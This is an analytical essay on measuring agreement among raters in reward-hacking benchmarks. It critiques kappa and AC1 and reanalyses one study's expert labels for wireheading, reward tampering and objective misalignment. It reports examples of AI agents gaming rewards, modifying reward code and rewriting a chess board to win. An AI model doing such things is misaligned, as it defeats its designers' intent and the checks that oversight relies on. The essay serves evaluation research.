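Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti drew attention to these effects in 1990 and called them paradoxes. One is high agreement with a low kappa, and the other is a higher kappa for raters whose totals differ. Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014) review the alternatives that followed. In 1993 Byrt, Bishop and Carlin separated the two effects with a prevalence index and a bias index. Let $a$ be the number of trajectories that both raters flag, $b$ and $c$ the numbers that only A and only B flag, and $d$ the number that neither flags. With $N$ trajectories in total,

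$$PI = \frac{a - d}{N}, \qquad BI = \frac{b - c}{N}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{(2P_o - 1) - PI^2 + BI^2}{1 - PI^2 + BI^2}$$

In the rare-hack table $PI$ is −0.94 and $BI$ is 0, which gives 0.14 as before. A lopsided split between "hack" and "clean" lowers kappa through $PI$, and a difference in thresholds raises it a little through $BI$. Setting both indices to zero leaves the prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa:

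$$\text{PABAK} = 2P_o - 1$$

PABAK is 0.90 for both tables at the start of this section. It is 0.90 for any two raters who agree on 95% of trajectories, because it only rescales raw agreement. Reporting it next to raw agreement therefore adds no information. For two categories, it is identical to the older coefficient S.

Kilem Gwet's AC1 is more ambitious. Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, assumes that raters guess only when they are unsure, and that they are right the rest of the time. A guess matches the other rater's label half the time. Nobody can observe how often raters guess, so Gwet approximates it by $4p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the pooled share of "hack" labels. That quantity is 1 when the labels split evenly and approaches 0 when nearly all of them are the same. Multiplying it by one half gives the chance term:

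$$AC_1 = \frac{P_o - P_e'}{1 - P_e'}, \qquad P_e' = 2p(1-p)$$

When hacks are common, $P_e'$ is 0.50 and AC1 is 0.90, the same as kappa. When they are rare, $P_e'$ drops to 0.058 and AC1 rises to 0.95, while kappa falls.

Gwet argues from examples such as one in which two raters classify 125 people as having or lacking some trait. The raters agree on 94.4% of them, yet Scott's pi is −0.03, which Gwet considers the opposite of what intuition suggests. Both raters say "yes" to 118 people, and for each of the other seven, one says "yes" and the other says "no". Whether −0.03 is absurd depends on whether anyone needs to know who lacks the trait, because the raters never agree that a particular person lacks it.

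Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, point out that $2p(1-p)$ is the probability that two unrelated raters with the same flag rate would disagree. AC1 subtracts this expected disagreement, whereas kappa subtracts the agreement expected by chance, so the two move in opposite directions. AC1 can therefore be high even when the raters' labels are unrelated. In one of their examples, two raters each say "yes" to 90% of cases and never both say "no". They match on 80% of cases, the lowest figure possible at those rates, yet AC1 is 0.76, while kappa is −0.11.

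The problem is worse for rare hacks. Two raters who each flagged 0.7% of runs at random, the rate of hacking METR found on its broader suite, would have an AC1 of 0.99. Gwet's assumption that lopsided labels mean few guesses also fits reward-hacking labels badly. A tired rater who skims million-character transcripts and calls them all clean will produce very lopsided labels while mostly guessing.

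Vach and Gerke leave open whether AC1 could have a separate use with its own scale, but they are firm that Landis and Koch's labels don't apply to it. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, a guide for radiologists, makes the same point. A benchmark paper that switches from kappa to AC1 and then reports "almost perfect" agreement is still using the labels for kappa.

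### What a low kappa says about the rare cases

The 95% agreement in the rare-hack table is only one percentage point above the lowest possible. When two experts each flag 3% of the trajectories, they can disagree on at most 6%, so their agreement can't fall below 94%.

A better way to describe such labels is to measure agreement on hacks and on clean runs separately. de Vet, Mokkink and colleagues (2013), in *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ*, recommend this for medical diagnoses:

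$$\text{positive agreement} = \frac{2a}{2a + b + c}, \qquad \text{negative agreement} = \frac{2d}{2d + b + c}$$

Positive agreement is how likely one rater is to call a trajectory a hack if the other does. It is 95% where hacks are common, but only 10/60, or 17%, where they are rare. Negative agreement is 95% where hacks are common and 97% where they are rare.

De Vet and colleagues illustrate the measure with two rheumatologists judging whether joint damage has progressed in 46 pairs of X-rays. They constructed the counts to resemble those of a published study. The doctors agree on 38 pairs both when they see the X-rays in chronological order and when the order is random, but kappa is 0.45 in the first case and 0.63 in the second. In chronological order, where they see progression in 80% of pairs, agreement is 89% on progression and 56% on its absence. In random order, agreement is 76% on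 progression and 86% on its absence. A doctor can use these percentages directly, whereas kappa depends on both the doctors' consistency and the make-up of the sample.

That is a criticism of kappa, but positive agreement also shows why kappa is informative about rare hacks. When both raters flag the same share $p$ of trajectories,

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{positive agreement} - p}{1 - p}$$

Two raters flagging at random would have a positive agreement of $p$, so kappa is positive agreement corrected for chance. In the rare-hack table, that is (0.167 − 0.03)/0.97, or 0.14. When a category is rare, the correction is tiny, so a low kappa means the raters can't reliably find the same few positives.

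Another of Gwet's counterexamples looks the strongest. Two raters each classify 90% of positive cases and 90% of negative cases correctly, and make their errors independently. They agree on 82% of cases, however common positives are. But kappa falls from 0.64 when 50% of cases are positive to 0.39 when 10% are and 0.07 when 1% are. Gwet thinks a good coefficient should stay high, because the raters' skill doesn't change.

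The raters' labels are less useful when hacks are rare, though. Among 1,000 trajectories with 10 hacks, each rater would catch 9 of the hacks and wrongly flag 10% of the clean runs, or 99, so only 8% of the flags would be right. With 500 hacks, 90% would be right. In this example, kappa is a bad measure of the raters' skill, but a low kappa is a reasonable warning about their labels.

### What to report instead

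Together, the examples show that no single coefficient can do all of this. In the row for different thresholds, A flags 55 trajectories and B flags 5 of those 55.

| | Raw | κ | PABAK | AC1 | Positive agreement | Negative agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacks common | 95% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 95% | 95% |
| Hacks rare, equal flag rates | 95% | 0.14 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 17% | 97% |
| Hacks rare, different thresholds | 95% | 0.16 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 17% | 97% |
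| Gemini and people, environment changes | 92.5% | −0.01 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0% | 96% |

Positive and negative agreement reveal the problem that PABAK and AC1 hide, but they can't distinguish the two rare-hack cases. Only the four counts in the two-by-two table can, because they show whether the disagreements run in one direction. Benchmark papers should therefore print the full table for each category and report positive and negative agreement alongside kappa. With three raters, they can print a table for each pair or release every rater's labels.

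The counts also show how many positives the figures are based on. If there are only one or two, it makes sense to label more runs, preferably ones likely to contain the rare category. But Erdmann and colleagues warn that non-random samples can badly bias estimates of agreement. Gwet's raters would have a kappa of 0.64 on a collection that was half hacks and 0.07 on one with a 1% rate, which an ordinary set of runs might have. Their positive agreement would also fall, from 82% to 17%. Benchmark developers who enrich their sample should disclose it, and should not present the resulting agreement as a forecast of how well experts would agree on ordinary runs.

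## How well do experts agree on each kind of reward hacking?

In one paragraph of an appendix, Akter and colleagues (2026) report a separate kappa for each of six kinds of reward hack. Agreement is highest for wireheading (0.902), in which an agent interferes with its own reward signal, and lowest for objective misalignment (0.756), in which it strays from the intended behaviour without any distinct exploit. The paper is a later version of the study that Shihab and colleagues posted in July 2025, with the same three researchers, the same 2,156 expert-labelled episodes and the same overall kappa of 0.847. The 2025 version gives only the overall figure.

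### The episodes and the six categories

Akter and colleagues studied small reinforcement-learning agents, not language models. They trained agents with five algorithms in each of 15 environments: five Atari games, four tasks in which simulated bodies learn to move (in the physics engine MuJoCo), three grid mazes, and three environments designed to provoke hacking (Proxy Trap, Tampering Test and Alignment Challenge). They repeated every combination with ten random seeds and collected 15,247 episodes. Three reinforcement-learning experts labelled 2,156 of them.

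For each episode, the researchers recorded the agent's states and actions, its proxy reward, and a score for the true objective. This record is much tidier than a language-model agent's million-character transcript, so experts probably agree more here than they would on such agents. If the experts could see both the proxy reward and the true score while labelling, some of their agreement also comes from reading the same two numbers.

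| Category | What the agent does | Example | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wireheading | Tries to modify its own reward processing or perception | Manipulating a robot's sensors | 0.902 |
| Specification gaming | Satisfies the literal reward but not its purpose | Pausing Tetris forever to avoid losing | 0.891 |
| Exploitation patterns | Systematically exploits bugs or edge cases in the environment | Using a glitch in simulated physics | 0.879 |
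| Reward tampering | Manipulates the reward signal or its computation | Changing the code that calculates the reward | 0.823 |
| Proxy optimization | Optimises a metric that tracks the true objective poorly | Raising click-through rates instead of user satisfaction | 0.812 |
| Objective misalignment | Deviates systematically from the intended behaviour | Taking inefficient paths through a maze | 0.756 |

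The definitions of these categories overlap considerably. The taxonomy lists the circling boat from CoastRunners under specification gaming, but the boat was also optimizing a metric that tracked racing poorly, which is proxy optimization. One of its examples of wireheading is "direct reward signal modification", which is close to the definition of reward tampering. Its signs of objective misalignment include "expert disagreement", so low agreement is almost part of that category's definition.

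Given these overlaps, kappas above 0.8 for five of the six categories are surprisingly high. Perhaps the experts had clear rules for borderline episodes, or few episodes were borderline. The annotation instructions might show which explanation is right, but Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026) acknowledge in their paper's *Responsible NLP Checklist* that they did not include the full text.

### Three experts and one kappa

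Cohen's kappa compares two raters, but this study had three, and Akter and colleagues do not say how they calculated it. They may have averaged the kappas of the three pairs, computed Fleiss' kappa and called it Cohen's, or had only two experts read each episode. The 2025 version has the same problem where it says that the five experts who settled the true objectives had to reach a "Cohen's κ" above 0.7.

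Averaging kappa over pairs of experts and using Fleiss' formula would probably give almost the same number, but either can obscure that one expert agrees less with the others. For example, pairwise kappas of 0.95, 0.80 and 0.79 also average 0.847.

Akter and colleagues also give no confidence intervals for the kappas, no totals for how often each expert used each label, and no table of which labels the experts confused. Readers therefore can't tell whether the experts disagreed over objective misalignment because one of them applied the label more loosely or because all three applied it to different episodes.

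The overall figure may measure either agreement on whether an episode contains a hack or agreement on which of seven labels fits it (the six categories and "clean").

### How many episodes are behind each figure?

The experts found hacking in roughly 459 episodes. The paper reports that 39.8% of these were specification gaming, 31.2% proxy optimization and 18.7% objective misalignment. If every hack belongs to exactly one category, that is about 183, 143 and 86 episodes, which leaves only about 47 for wireheading, reward tampering and exploitation patterns combined.

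At most 18 of those can be wireheading, because the taxonomy rates its severity only as "critical" and Akter and colleagues report that fewer than 4% of hacks were critical. These few episodes may come mostly from one or two environments. An agent playing Breakout can't normally reach the code that computes its reward, but the Tampering Test environment presumably makes something like that possible.

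The next table estimates what each kappa implies for two experts who both read all 2,156 episodes and use any given label as often as each other. Purely for illustration, it divides the 47 remaining episodes evenly among the three rare categories. The intervals use the approximate standard error given earlier and are capped at 1.

| Category | κ | Estimated episodes | Episodes in dispute | Approximate 95% interval |
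|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wireheading | 0.902 | 16 | 3 | 0.79 to 1.00 |
| Specification gaming | 0.891 | 183 | 36 | 0.86 to 0.93 |
| Exploitation patterns | 0.879 | 16 | 4 | 0.76 to 1.00 |
| Reward tampering | 0.823 | 16 | 6 | 0.68 to 0.97 |
| Proxy optimization | 0.812 | 143 | 50 | 0.76 to 0.86 |
| Objective misalignment | 0.756 | 86 | 40 | 0.68 to 0.83 |

Wireheading has the highest kappa in the study, but that may depend on three or four disputed episodes. If the experts had split over three more, it would have dropped from first to near last in agreement. Akter and colleagues attribute the high agreement to wireheading being concrete and observable. That is plausible, but sixteen or so episodes are too few to establish it.

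The gap in agreement between specification gaming and objective misalignment is much better supported. It is 0.135, about three times its standard error, and both categories have enough episodes to give a meaningful estimate. The evidence that objective misalignment is harder to label than proxy optimization is weak, because that gap is only 0.056, with a standard error of about 0.046. Reward tampering could rank almost anywhere.

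These intervals are rough. A third expert adds information, which would narrow them. But the episodes aren't independent, which would widen the intervals, because many come from the same environment and algorithm, and some presumably from the same training run. The rare categories might also contain more than 47 episodes if hacks could have more than one category.

Each of the two experts would label an estimated 86 episodes as objective misalignment, and they would agree on 66 of them. They would therefore disagree about 40 of the 106 episodes that at least one of them gave this label (38%). For specification gaming, they would disagree about 36 of 201 (18%).

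### Is the dispute about the type of hack or about whether there was one?

The disputed episodes in the table add up to 139. That total counts a dispute between two kinds of hack twice, once under each kind, and a dispute between a hack and "clean" once. If the overall kappa of 0.847 covers all seven labels, the experts disagreed on about 121 episodes. The difference of about 18 must be the disputes between two kinds of hack, which leaves about 103 between a hack and "clean".

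If the overall kappa instead measures only whether an episode contains a hack, the split is about 14 to 111. On either reading, well over 80% of the disagreement would be about whether there was a hack.

This assumes that the experts' category kappas include the clean episodes. That seems likely, because Akter and colleagues attribute the low kappa for objective misalignment to the difficulty of telling misaligned behaviour from merely suboptimal behaviour, which is a distinction between hacked and clean episodes. Overlaps between the six categories seem to have caused little of the disagreement, so merging them into one would remove only a small part of it.

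### Do detectors struggle where experts disagree?

Akter and colleagues built one automatic detector for each category and scored it against the experts' labels. Their main measure is F1, which combines precision and recall:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

F1 equals positive agreement when the detector is treated as one rater and the reference label as the other, so a detector's F1 can be compared with the positive agreement between two experts. *Better to be in agreement than in bad company*, a critical analysis of kappa-like statistics, treats F1 as a measure of agreement and notes that Hripcsak and Rothschild (2005), in *Agreement, the F-Measure, and Reliability in Information Retrieval*, suggested replacing kappa with it in medical settings. The next table estimates the positive agreement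 between experts from the kappas and episode counts above.

| Category | Experts' positive agreement (estimated) | Detector precision | Detector recall | Detector F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wireheading | 0.90 | 0.812 | 0.847 | 0.829 |
| Specification gaming | 0.90 | 0.823 | 0.871 | 0.846 |
| Exploitation patterns | 0.88 | 0.751 | 0.798 | 0.774 |
| Reward tampering | 0.82 | 0.721 | 0.748 | 0.734 |
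| Proxy optimization | 0.82 | 0.789 | 0.834 | 0.811 |
| Objective misalignment | 0.77 | 0.776 | 0.812 | 0.794 |

Expert agreement and detector scores don't correspond closely across categories. Objective misalignment has the lowest expert agreement, but its detector scores higher than those for reward tampering and exploitation patterns. That detector matches the reference labels slightly more often than two experts would match each other.

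A model can agree with raters more than they agree with each other, although people often treat agreement between raters as a ceiling on how well a program can do. *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (Richie, Grover and Tsui, 2022) shows this with simulations. In the simplest one, two raters assign yes-or-no labels with some randomness, and a statistical model learns from both of them. The raters match each other with an average F1 of 0.58, while the model matches them with an average of 0.67. The model always predicts the more likely label, so it doesn't reproduce the raters' random errors. If the raters have different thresholds, the model learns one between them and is closer to each rater than they are to each other. The model can still match the raters better than they match each other when they agree fairly well, with a kappa of about 0.6.

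A detector can therefore score 0.794 on a category where experts reach only 0.77. If Akter and colleagues combined the three experts' labels, the reference labels may also be less noisy than any one expert's. But a good F1 doesn't show that the labels are right, because the detectors are judged only against those labels and not against an independent truth. The same is true of Richie and colleagues' model, which they judge against their raters' labels.

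The detector for objective misalignment learns which sequences of three actions are normal in an environment and flags an episode if its actions are more than two standard deviations harder to predict than usual. It doesn't take into account what the designer wanted. The taxonomy also lists "unusual action sequences" as a sign of objective misalignment, so if the experts used the taxonomy as a guide, they and the detector were partly looking for the same thing. Agreement between the experts and the detector would then be weaker evidence that either had identified a departure from the designer's intent.

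The experts can't have relied on unusualness alone, though. Akter and colleagues examined 50 false positives, episodes that a detector flagged but the experts had labelled clean. In 42% of them, the agent was exploring a novel but legitimate strategy that the detector misclassified as objective misalignment. For example, a simulated runner called HalfCheetah tried moving backwards early in training, which eventually led to a 12% gain in energy efficiency. In another 18% of the false positives, the agent was simply playing badly.

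### Why the detector scores are hard to compare

Reward tampering's low F1 probably reflects its detector more than the experts. The detector checks for anomalies in ten statistics of the reward signal, such as its variance and the number of sudden jumps, and noisy environments often set it off. Akter and colleagues set its threshold at the 90th percentile of the training data, so it should flag about a tenth of similar episodes, or about 216 of 2,156. If the categories are exclusive, at most 47 episodes can contain tampering, so precision could be no higher than 22%, yet the reported figure is 72%.

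One possible explanation is that the researchers counted a flag as correct if the episode contained any kind of hack. They did something similar when they tested the detectors on three well-known cases. The objective misalignment detector flagged the Tetris agent that paused forever, with a confidence of 0.91, and they presented this as a success, although their taxonomy lists the case under specification gaming. Other possible explanations include overlapping categories and a threshold that changed in use. But if flags for the wrong kind of hack were counted as correct, an F1 of 0.794 doesn't show that the detector can recognise objective misalignment in particular.

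Akter and colleagues report the wireheading detector's recall as 0.847 ± 0.030, a 95% interval from five rounds of testing on held-out data. The reported intervals must leave out most of the uncertainty that comes from having so few hacks, because sampling variation alone would give about ±0.17 with 18 wireheading cases, and about ±0.033 even if all 459 hacks had been wireheading. For reward tampering, recall on 16 cases would be uncertain by about ±0.21, so the detector's lower F1 could easily be due to chance.

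The comparison shows only that the level of agreement between experts doesn't determine a detector's score, so neither can stand in for the other in a benchmark. Estimating how much the disagreement distorts a detector's measured recall requires a separate calculation, with assumptions about who was wrong.

### The episodes no expert labelled

The researchers labeled the remaining 13,091 episodes with the circular consensus rule, which counts an episode as hacked if at least three of the six detectors flagged it. The 2025 version gives a hacking rate of 23.7% across all 15,247 episodes, compared with the experts' 21.3%. That similarity only weakly supports the consensus labels, because the researchers had tuned the detectors' thresholds to match the experts.

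The three-detector rule is also an odd substitute for three raters, because each detector was built for one kind of hack, while the experts were each looking for every kind. A pure case of wireheading might set off only the wireheading detector, and the rule would count it as clean. But more episodes set off three or more detectors (23.7%) than one or two (18.3%), which suggests that the detectors respond to many of the same signals.

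Akter and colleagues reviewed 50 episodes that only one or two detectors had flagged. They judged that 44% combined several kinds of hacking, 32% showed hacking outside the taxonomy (such as an agent that lost early on purpose to mislead an opponent's model of it), and 24% were false alarms. If that sample is representative, about 1,800 of the 13,091 episodes (14%) contain hacking that the consensus rule missed. The true rate could then be well above 23.7%, unless the rule also wrongly flagged many clean episodes.

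The expert-labelled set also contains hacks that don't fit the taxonomy. Of 50 hacks that the experts identified and the detectors missed, 26% involved bugs that fitted none of the six categories. It is unclear which category, if any, the experts gave these hacks. If they gave none, fewer than 47 episodes remain for the three rare categories.

The 2026 paper also repeats some consensus figures without their caveat. In its discussion of hacking patterns, it reports that rates vary from 18.4% to 31.2% across environments. In the 2025 version, those are the detector-based rates for the MuJoCo tasks and the Atari games, while the experts' labels give 16.2% and 28.7%, respectively.

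## Why is objective misalignment harder to label?

Experts agreed least about objective misalignment partly because of how the taxonomy defines its categories. Wireheading, in which an agent interferes with its own reward signal, leaves traces. The detector that Akter and colleagues built for it compares checksums, short codes computed from a file's contents that change if the file is edited, and logs the program's requests to the operating system. An expert who can see that the agent overwrote its reward function has most of the evidence they need. Reward tampering also tends to leave signs, such as a sudden spike in reward or an impossible score.

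Objective misalignment, by contrast, is a "systematic deviation from intended behavioral patterns". To apply this definition, a rater has to decide what the designer intended, whether the agent departed from it, and whether the departure was systematic. The third judgment is especially hard because raters label one episode at a time, and one episode can't show what an agent usually does.

Akter and colleagues blame the low kappa on the distinction between misaligned and merely suboptimal behaviour, which "requires judgment about designer intent". A suboptimal agent and a misaligned one can take the same actions, so the rater needs some idea of what the designer wanted. Intent matters for wireheading too, since a designer could ask an agent to repair a broken reward function, but raters rarely have to think about it because nearly all designers want agents to leave the reward alone.

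This can't be the whole explanation, because the definition of specification gaming also refers to intent, yet the experts agreed on that category almost as well as on wireheading. The difference may be in what the researchers recorded. The taxonomy lists a high proxy reward with poor true performance as a sign of specification gaming, and the record of each episode included both scores. The true score already expressed the designer's intent as a number, and a big gap between the two scores is easy to spot. The listed signs of objective misalignment include no such gap. When the true score isn't enough to decide the label, experts have to rely on their own idea of how a well-behaved agent would act.

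### Who decides what the designer intended?

In this study, a committee of three researchers and two practitioners set the true objectives. Shihab and colleagues took them through a modified Delphi process, in which experts give their judgments over several rounds, usually seeing a summary of the others' answers between rounds. The five rated the relevance of each proposed objective from 1 to 5 and justified their ratings in writing. To be accepted, an objective needed a 4 or 5 from at least 80% of them. For simulated applications such as a recommendation system, the experts also played the parts of users, developers and business stakeholders to find conflicts between those groups.

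With five experts, 80% agreement means four of them, so an objective could be accepted even if one expert objected. The reference labels then reflect the majority's view of what the agent was supposed to do. A rater who shares the dissenter's view will appear to make mistakes, even after reading every episode correctly.

The team also required a kappa above 0.7, which is hard to reconcile with the 80% rule. Suppose every accepted objective had four high ratings and one low one. On each objective, 6 of the 10 possible pairs of experts agree, a proportion of 0.6. The agreement expected by chance is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, so Fleiss' kappa is −0.25. If the ratings count only as high or low, kappa can't be positive for any set of accepted objectives. The team must have included proposals that the experts rejected, or calculated kappa from the full five-point scale.

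The committee's choice of true objectives affects which episodes look misaligned. For the simulated bodies, one true objective was energy efficiency, so Akter and colleagues could count HalfCheetah's backward running as legitimate exploration, since it eventually saved energy. If the committee had cared only about forward distance, the same episodes would have looked much more like misalignment. The choices for other environments are difficult to check because the 2026 paper refers readers to an appendix for the definitions of the true objectives, but that appendix describes comparison methods instead.

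The true objectives are weighted formulas, and Akter and colleagues tested how much the weights matter. They varied the weight on completing the task from 0.5 to 0.9 for the Atari games, and the weight on distance from 0.4 to 0.8 for the simulated bodies. They call this a ±20% variation, although it is closer to ±30% if the original weights were in the middle of those ranges. Estimated hacking rates changed by at most 3.2%, and all findings that had been significant at the 1% level remained so.

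This result is fairly reassuring about the overall rate, but less so about objective misalignment. If the 3.2% is in percentage points, it amounts to as many as 69 of the 2,156 episodes, and only about 86 episodes were objective misalignment. The paper doesn't break the result down by category or explain how new weights changed the labels, which the experts could have revised only by going back to the episodes.

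Changing the weights also can't reveal that the committee left something out of the formula. Suppose an agent takes 30 steps to leave a maze when 12 would do, so its efficiency is 12/30 = 0.4. If the formula gives a weight of 0.7 to reaching the exit and 0.3 to efficiency, the agent scores 0.82. Changing the first weight to 0.5 or 0.9 changes the score to 0.70 or 0.94. If the formula only rewards reaching the exit, the agent gets a perfect score whatever the weights.

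Shihab and colleagues acknowledge that their framework needs well-defined objectives and is of limited use where people disagree about them. In the 2026 version, they describe reinforcement learning as a setting "where ground truth is unambiguous", in contrast to language models, where labels are noisier. That description is reasonable for wireheading, but in the appendix they refer to the "inherent subjectivity" of objective misalignment.

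### Disagreement as a symptom

The taxonomy lists "expert disagreement" as an indicator of objective misalignment, which is odd, because experts who label separately can't see whether they disagree. The indicator could still influence the labels in two ways.

A rater might label an episode objective misalignment because they expect other experts to disagree about it. Ambiguous episodes would then accumulate in the category and lower its kappa, even if every expert was careful.

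Alternatively, whoever settles the disputes might treat disagreement among the experts as evidence of objective misalignment. This would affect the reference labels but not kappa, which is calculated from the original labels. Suppose the experts agree on 60 cases of objective misalignment and are split over 40 other episodes. Judged on their merits, 20 of the 40 would go into the category and 20 elsewhere. If disagreement counts as evidence, all 40 might go in. The category would then grow from 80 episodes to 100, and its disputed share would rise from 25% to 40%. The other categories would lose their disputed cases and appear more reliable than they are.

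Akter and colleagues don't say whether the experts used the indicator in either way. It is only an indicator, so an episode could be a clear case of objective misalignment without any disagreement. But if the experts used it when labelling, some of the low agreement comes from the design of the category and would remain even if the raters made no mistakes.

### One long route, three labels

One of the taxonomy's examples of objective misalignment is a navigation agent that takes inefficient paths. The maze agent, which took 30 steps instead of 12, fits this example, but a rater could defend at least three readings of its behaviour.

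| Reading | Label it supports | Evidence that would favour it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent isn't very good at mazes yet | Clean | Its routes vary from run to run and get shorter with more training |
| The reward ignores path length | Specification gaming | The reward has no cost per step, and adding one before retraining shortens the route |
| The agent learned the wrong goal | Objective misalignment | It keeps detouring to the same object, even when researchers move the object |

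The first reading is the most ordinary, since most agents perform badly early in training. Under this reading, the label is "clean" because poor performance alone isn't hacking.

On the second reading, the agent gets one point for reaching the exit, however long it takes. An agent that takes a detour satisfies the literal reward but not its purpose, which matches the definition of specification gaming. But the detour earns nothing extra, so "gaming" seems too strong a word. Under the formal definition from Skalse and colleagues, these two routes don't show that the proxy is hackable, because the proxy would have to give the worse route a strictly higher reward, and it gives both the same.

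The rater would also need to know how the agent was trained. Reinforcement-learning algorithms usually discount later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, reaching the exit is worth 0.886 after 12 steps and 0.740 after 30. Training can therefore favour the shorter route even if the reward function doesn't include path length, and a rater who reads only the reward function would miss this.

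For the third reading, suppose the exit was always next to a green door during training. In the new maze the door is somewhere else, and the agent goes to the door before it leaves. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent has learned a goal that coincided with the intended one in training but differs from it elsewhere. This reading seems to fit objective misalignment best. However, if every step reduces the reward, the detour also lowers the agent's proxy reward, so the agent doesn't get the high score that reward hacking requires. A rater who starts from the general definition of reward hacking might therefore label the episode clean, even though a rater who starts from the category's definition would label it a hack.

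The episode contains almost none of the evidence in the table. The rater would need to see later versions of the agent, the training settings or a maze with the door moved. The readings can also be true at the same time, because an agent is more likely to keep a wrong goal if its reward barely penalises detours.

Objective misalignment is harder to label because its definition requires the deviation to be systematic, and a single case can't show that. Without evidence of a pattern, raters may see goals that aren't there. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) makes this criticism of research on AI "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals. It compares that research with attempts to teach apes sign language in the 1960s and 1970s, when researchers relied on striking anecdotes and often read too much into them. The paper gives the example of a tennis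 player who calls an opponent's serve out when it was in. The player could be cheating or mistaken, and only a pattern of calls would show which.

Summerfield and colleagues discuss a 2025 study by Bondarenko and colleagues in which language models played chess against Stockfish, a powerful chess program. OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of its games, and Summerfield and colleagues accept that this justifies saying it often hacks. But the study also counted unexpected moves as hacks, because the model might be trying to confuse its opponent. Summerfield and colleagues point out that the model might simply have played a bad move. A rater can check the log for attempts to rewrite the board, but has to infer why the model made an odd move before labeling it a hack.

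They recommend comparing behaviour with control conditions and cite the principle of parsimony, that one should not assume a complex mental process if a simpler explanation will do. In the maze, moving the green door would be a control condition, and until someone had moved it, raters following parsimony would attribute the behaviour to poor skill. This default would probably raise agreement, since unsure raters would all choose the same label, but they would also miss some agents that had learned the wrong goal.

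Defenders of research on scheming have two good replies. The first is that describing an agent's beliefs and goals is often the most accurate description available, and strategic deception is hard to define without mentioning what the deceiver believes. This is compatible with asking for controls. If the agent follows the green door wherever researchers put it, the researchers can reasonably say that the door is its goal without taking a view on whether it has a mind. The second reply is that a single case can be enough to refute a claim that a model never does something. This works well for wireheading, where one altered reward function is a counterexample, but it doesn't help with a category that requires a systematic pattern.

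### Three sources of disagreement

Experts can disagree about the maze for different reasons. In *Why Don't You Do It Right?*, Sandri, Leonardelli and colleagues (2023) classified the reasons for disagreement over offensive language on Twitter, including subjectivity, sloppiness and a lack of context. Apart from carelessness, three sources of disagreement seem to matter most for objective misalignment.

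- **Missing evidence.** Two experts make different guesses about why the agent took the long route, and would agree if they saw what it did after someone moved the door.
- **A vague boundary.** They know everything about the agent but differ on whether 30 steps instead of 12 is bad enough to count as a deviation. A rule such as "more than twice the shortest route" would settle this.
- **Different values.** Suppose the maze is a hospital, and the agent is a delivery robot that goes the long way round to avoid a ward where patients are sleeping. One expert thinks it should have been quick and the other thinks it should have been quiet. More data about the robot won't help. Someone has to choose an objective, as the Delphi committee did.

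Hiring more raters can make a label more reliable without making it valid. If each expert who reads an ambiguous episode has a 60% chance of calling it misaligned, any two experts will agree 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time, however many experts there are. But the majority verdict becomes more stable as the panel grows. A panel of three will call the episode misaligned 65% of the time, a panel of 11 will do so 75% of the time, and a panel of 101 about 98% of the time. If none of the 101 experts has seen the evidence that would settle the question, their majority verdict only shows which guess is more common.

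More raters help if the evidence is in the record but easy to overlook, because one of them may find what the others missed. They also help cancel out careless mistakes. When the boundary is vague, their labels show how most experts read it, which might be a good basis for a clearer rule. When the raters' values differ, researchers can use a larger panel to measure the split, but the answer depends on whom they ask. A panel of nurses might judge the delivery robot differently from a panel of engineers.

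Language research offers some evidence that disagreement can persist when researchers collect more ratings and vary how much context raters see. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, found that it very often did in judgments about whether one sentence follows from another. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, reports that the 2019 study found plausible variation in at least 20% of its data, and argues that researchers should treat such variation as information instead of noise. She avoids calling it "disagreement" because that word suggests that only one view can be right, and she reserves "error" for differences with causes such as slips of attention.

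How far this applies to objective misalignment depends on why the experts disagree. If the definition doesn't say how inefficient a route has to be, two experts who draw the line in different places may both have a defensible label. But whether the agent would follow the green door is a matter of fact, so if two experts give different answers, one of them is wrong, and their disagreement shouldn't be treated as a legitimate difference in perspective. *Perspectivist Approaches to Natural Language Processing*, a survey, reports that much of the research that preserves individual raters' labels is about highly subjective uses of language. The lessons of that research probably transfer better to disputes over values than to disputes over facts. Plank herself calls separating errors from meaningful variation an important challenge.

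One way to start separating them is to have the same expert label the same episode twice. *Consistency is Key* (2023) proposes combining agreement between raters with each rater's agreement with themselves. If two experts repeat their own labels but disagree with each other, they probably have different views. If they can't repeat their own labels, it is more likely that the episode is ambiguous or difficult, or that they are making mistakes. However, an expert who has misunderstood the rubric may misapply it the same way both times. Akter and colleagues report no repeat labels, so this check isn't available for their 0.756.

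### Causes, behaviour and harm in ATBench

*ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows a similar contrast between categories, though it isn't a benchmark of reward hacking. It contains 1,000 synthetic trajectories in which language-model agents use tools, 497 of them unsafe. Each unsafe trajectory has separate labels for the risk source (where the danger came from, such as malicious instructions hidden in a web page), the failure mode (what the agent did wrong) and the resulting harm.

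Three graduate students with backgrounds in agent safety independently labelled 50 of the unsafe trajectories. The table compares their labels with the benchmark's final ones. The adjusted figures are the coefficient S, which corrects for chance agreement by assuming that all categories are equally likely. The last column shows how many labels reviewers changed when they checked the whole benchmark before its release.

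| | Categories | Match with final labels | Average match | Adjusted for chance | Labels changed in review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk source | 8 | 82–86% | 84.7% | 0.82 | 64 |
| Failure mode | 14 | 60–72% | 67.3% | 0.65 | 67 |
| Harm | 10 | 80–88% | 84.7% | 0.83 | 34 |

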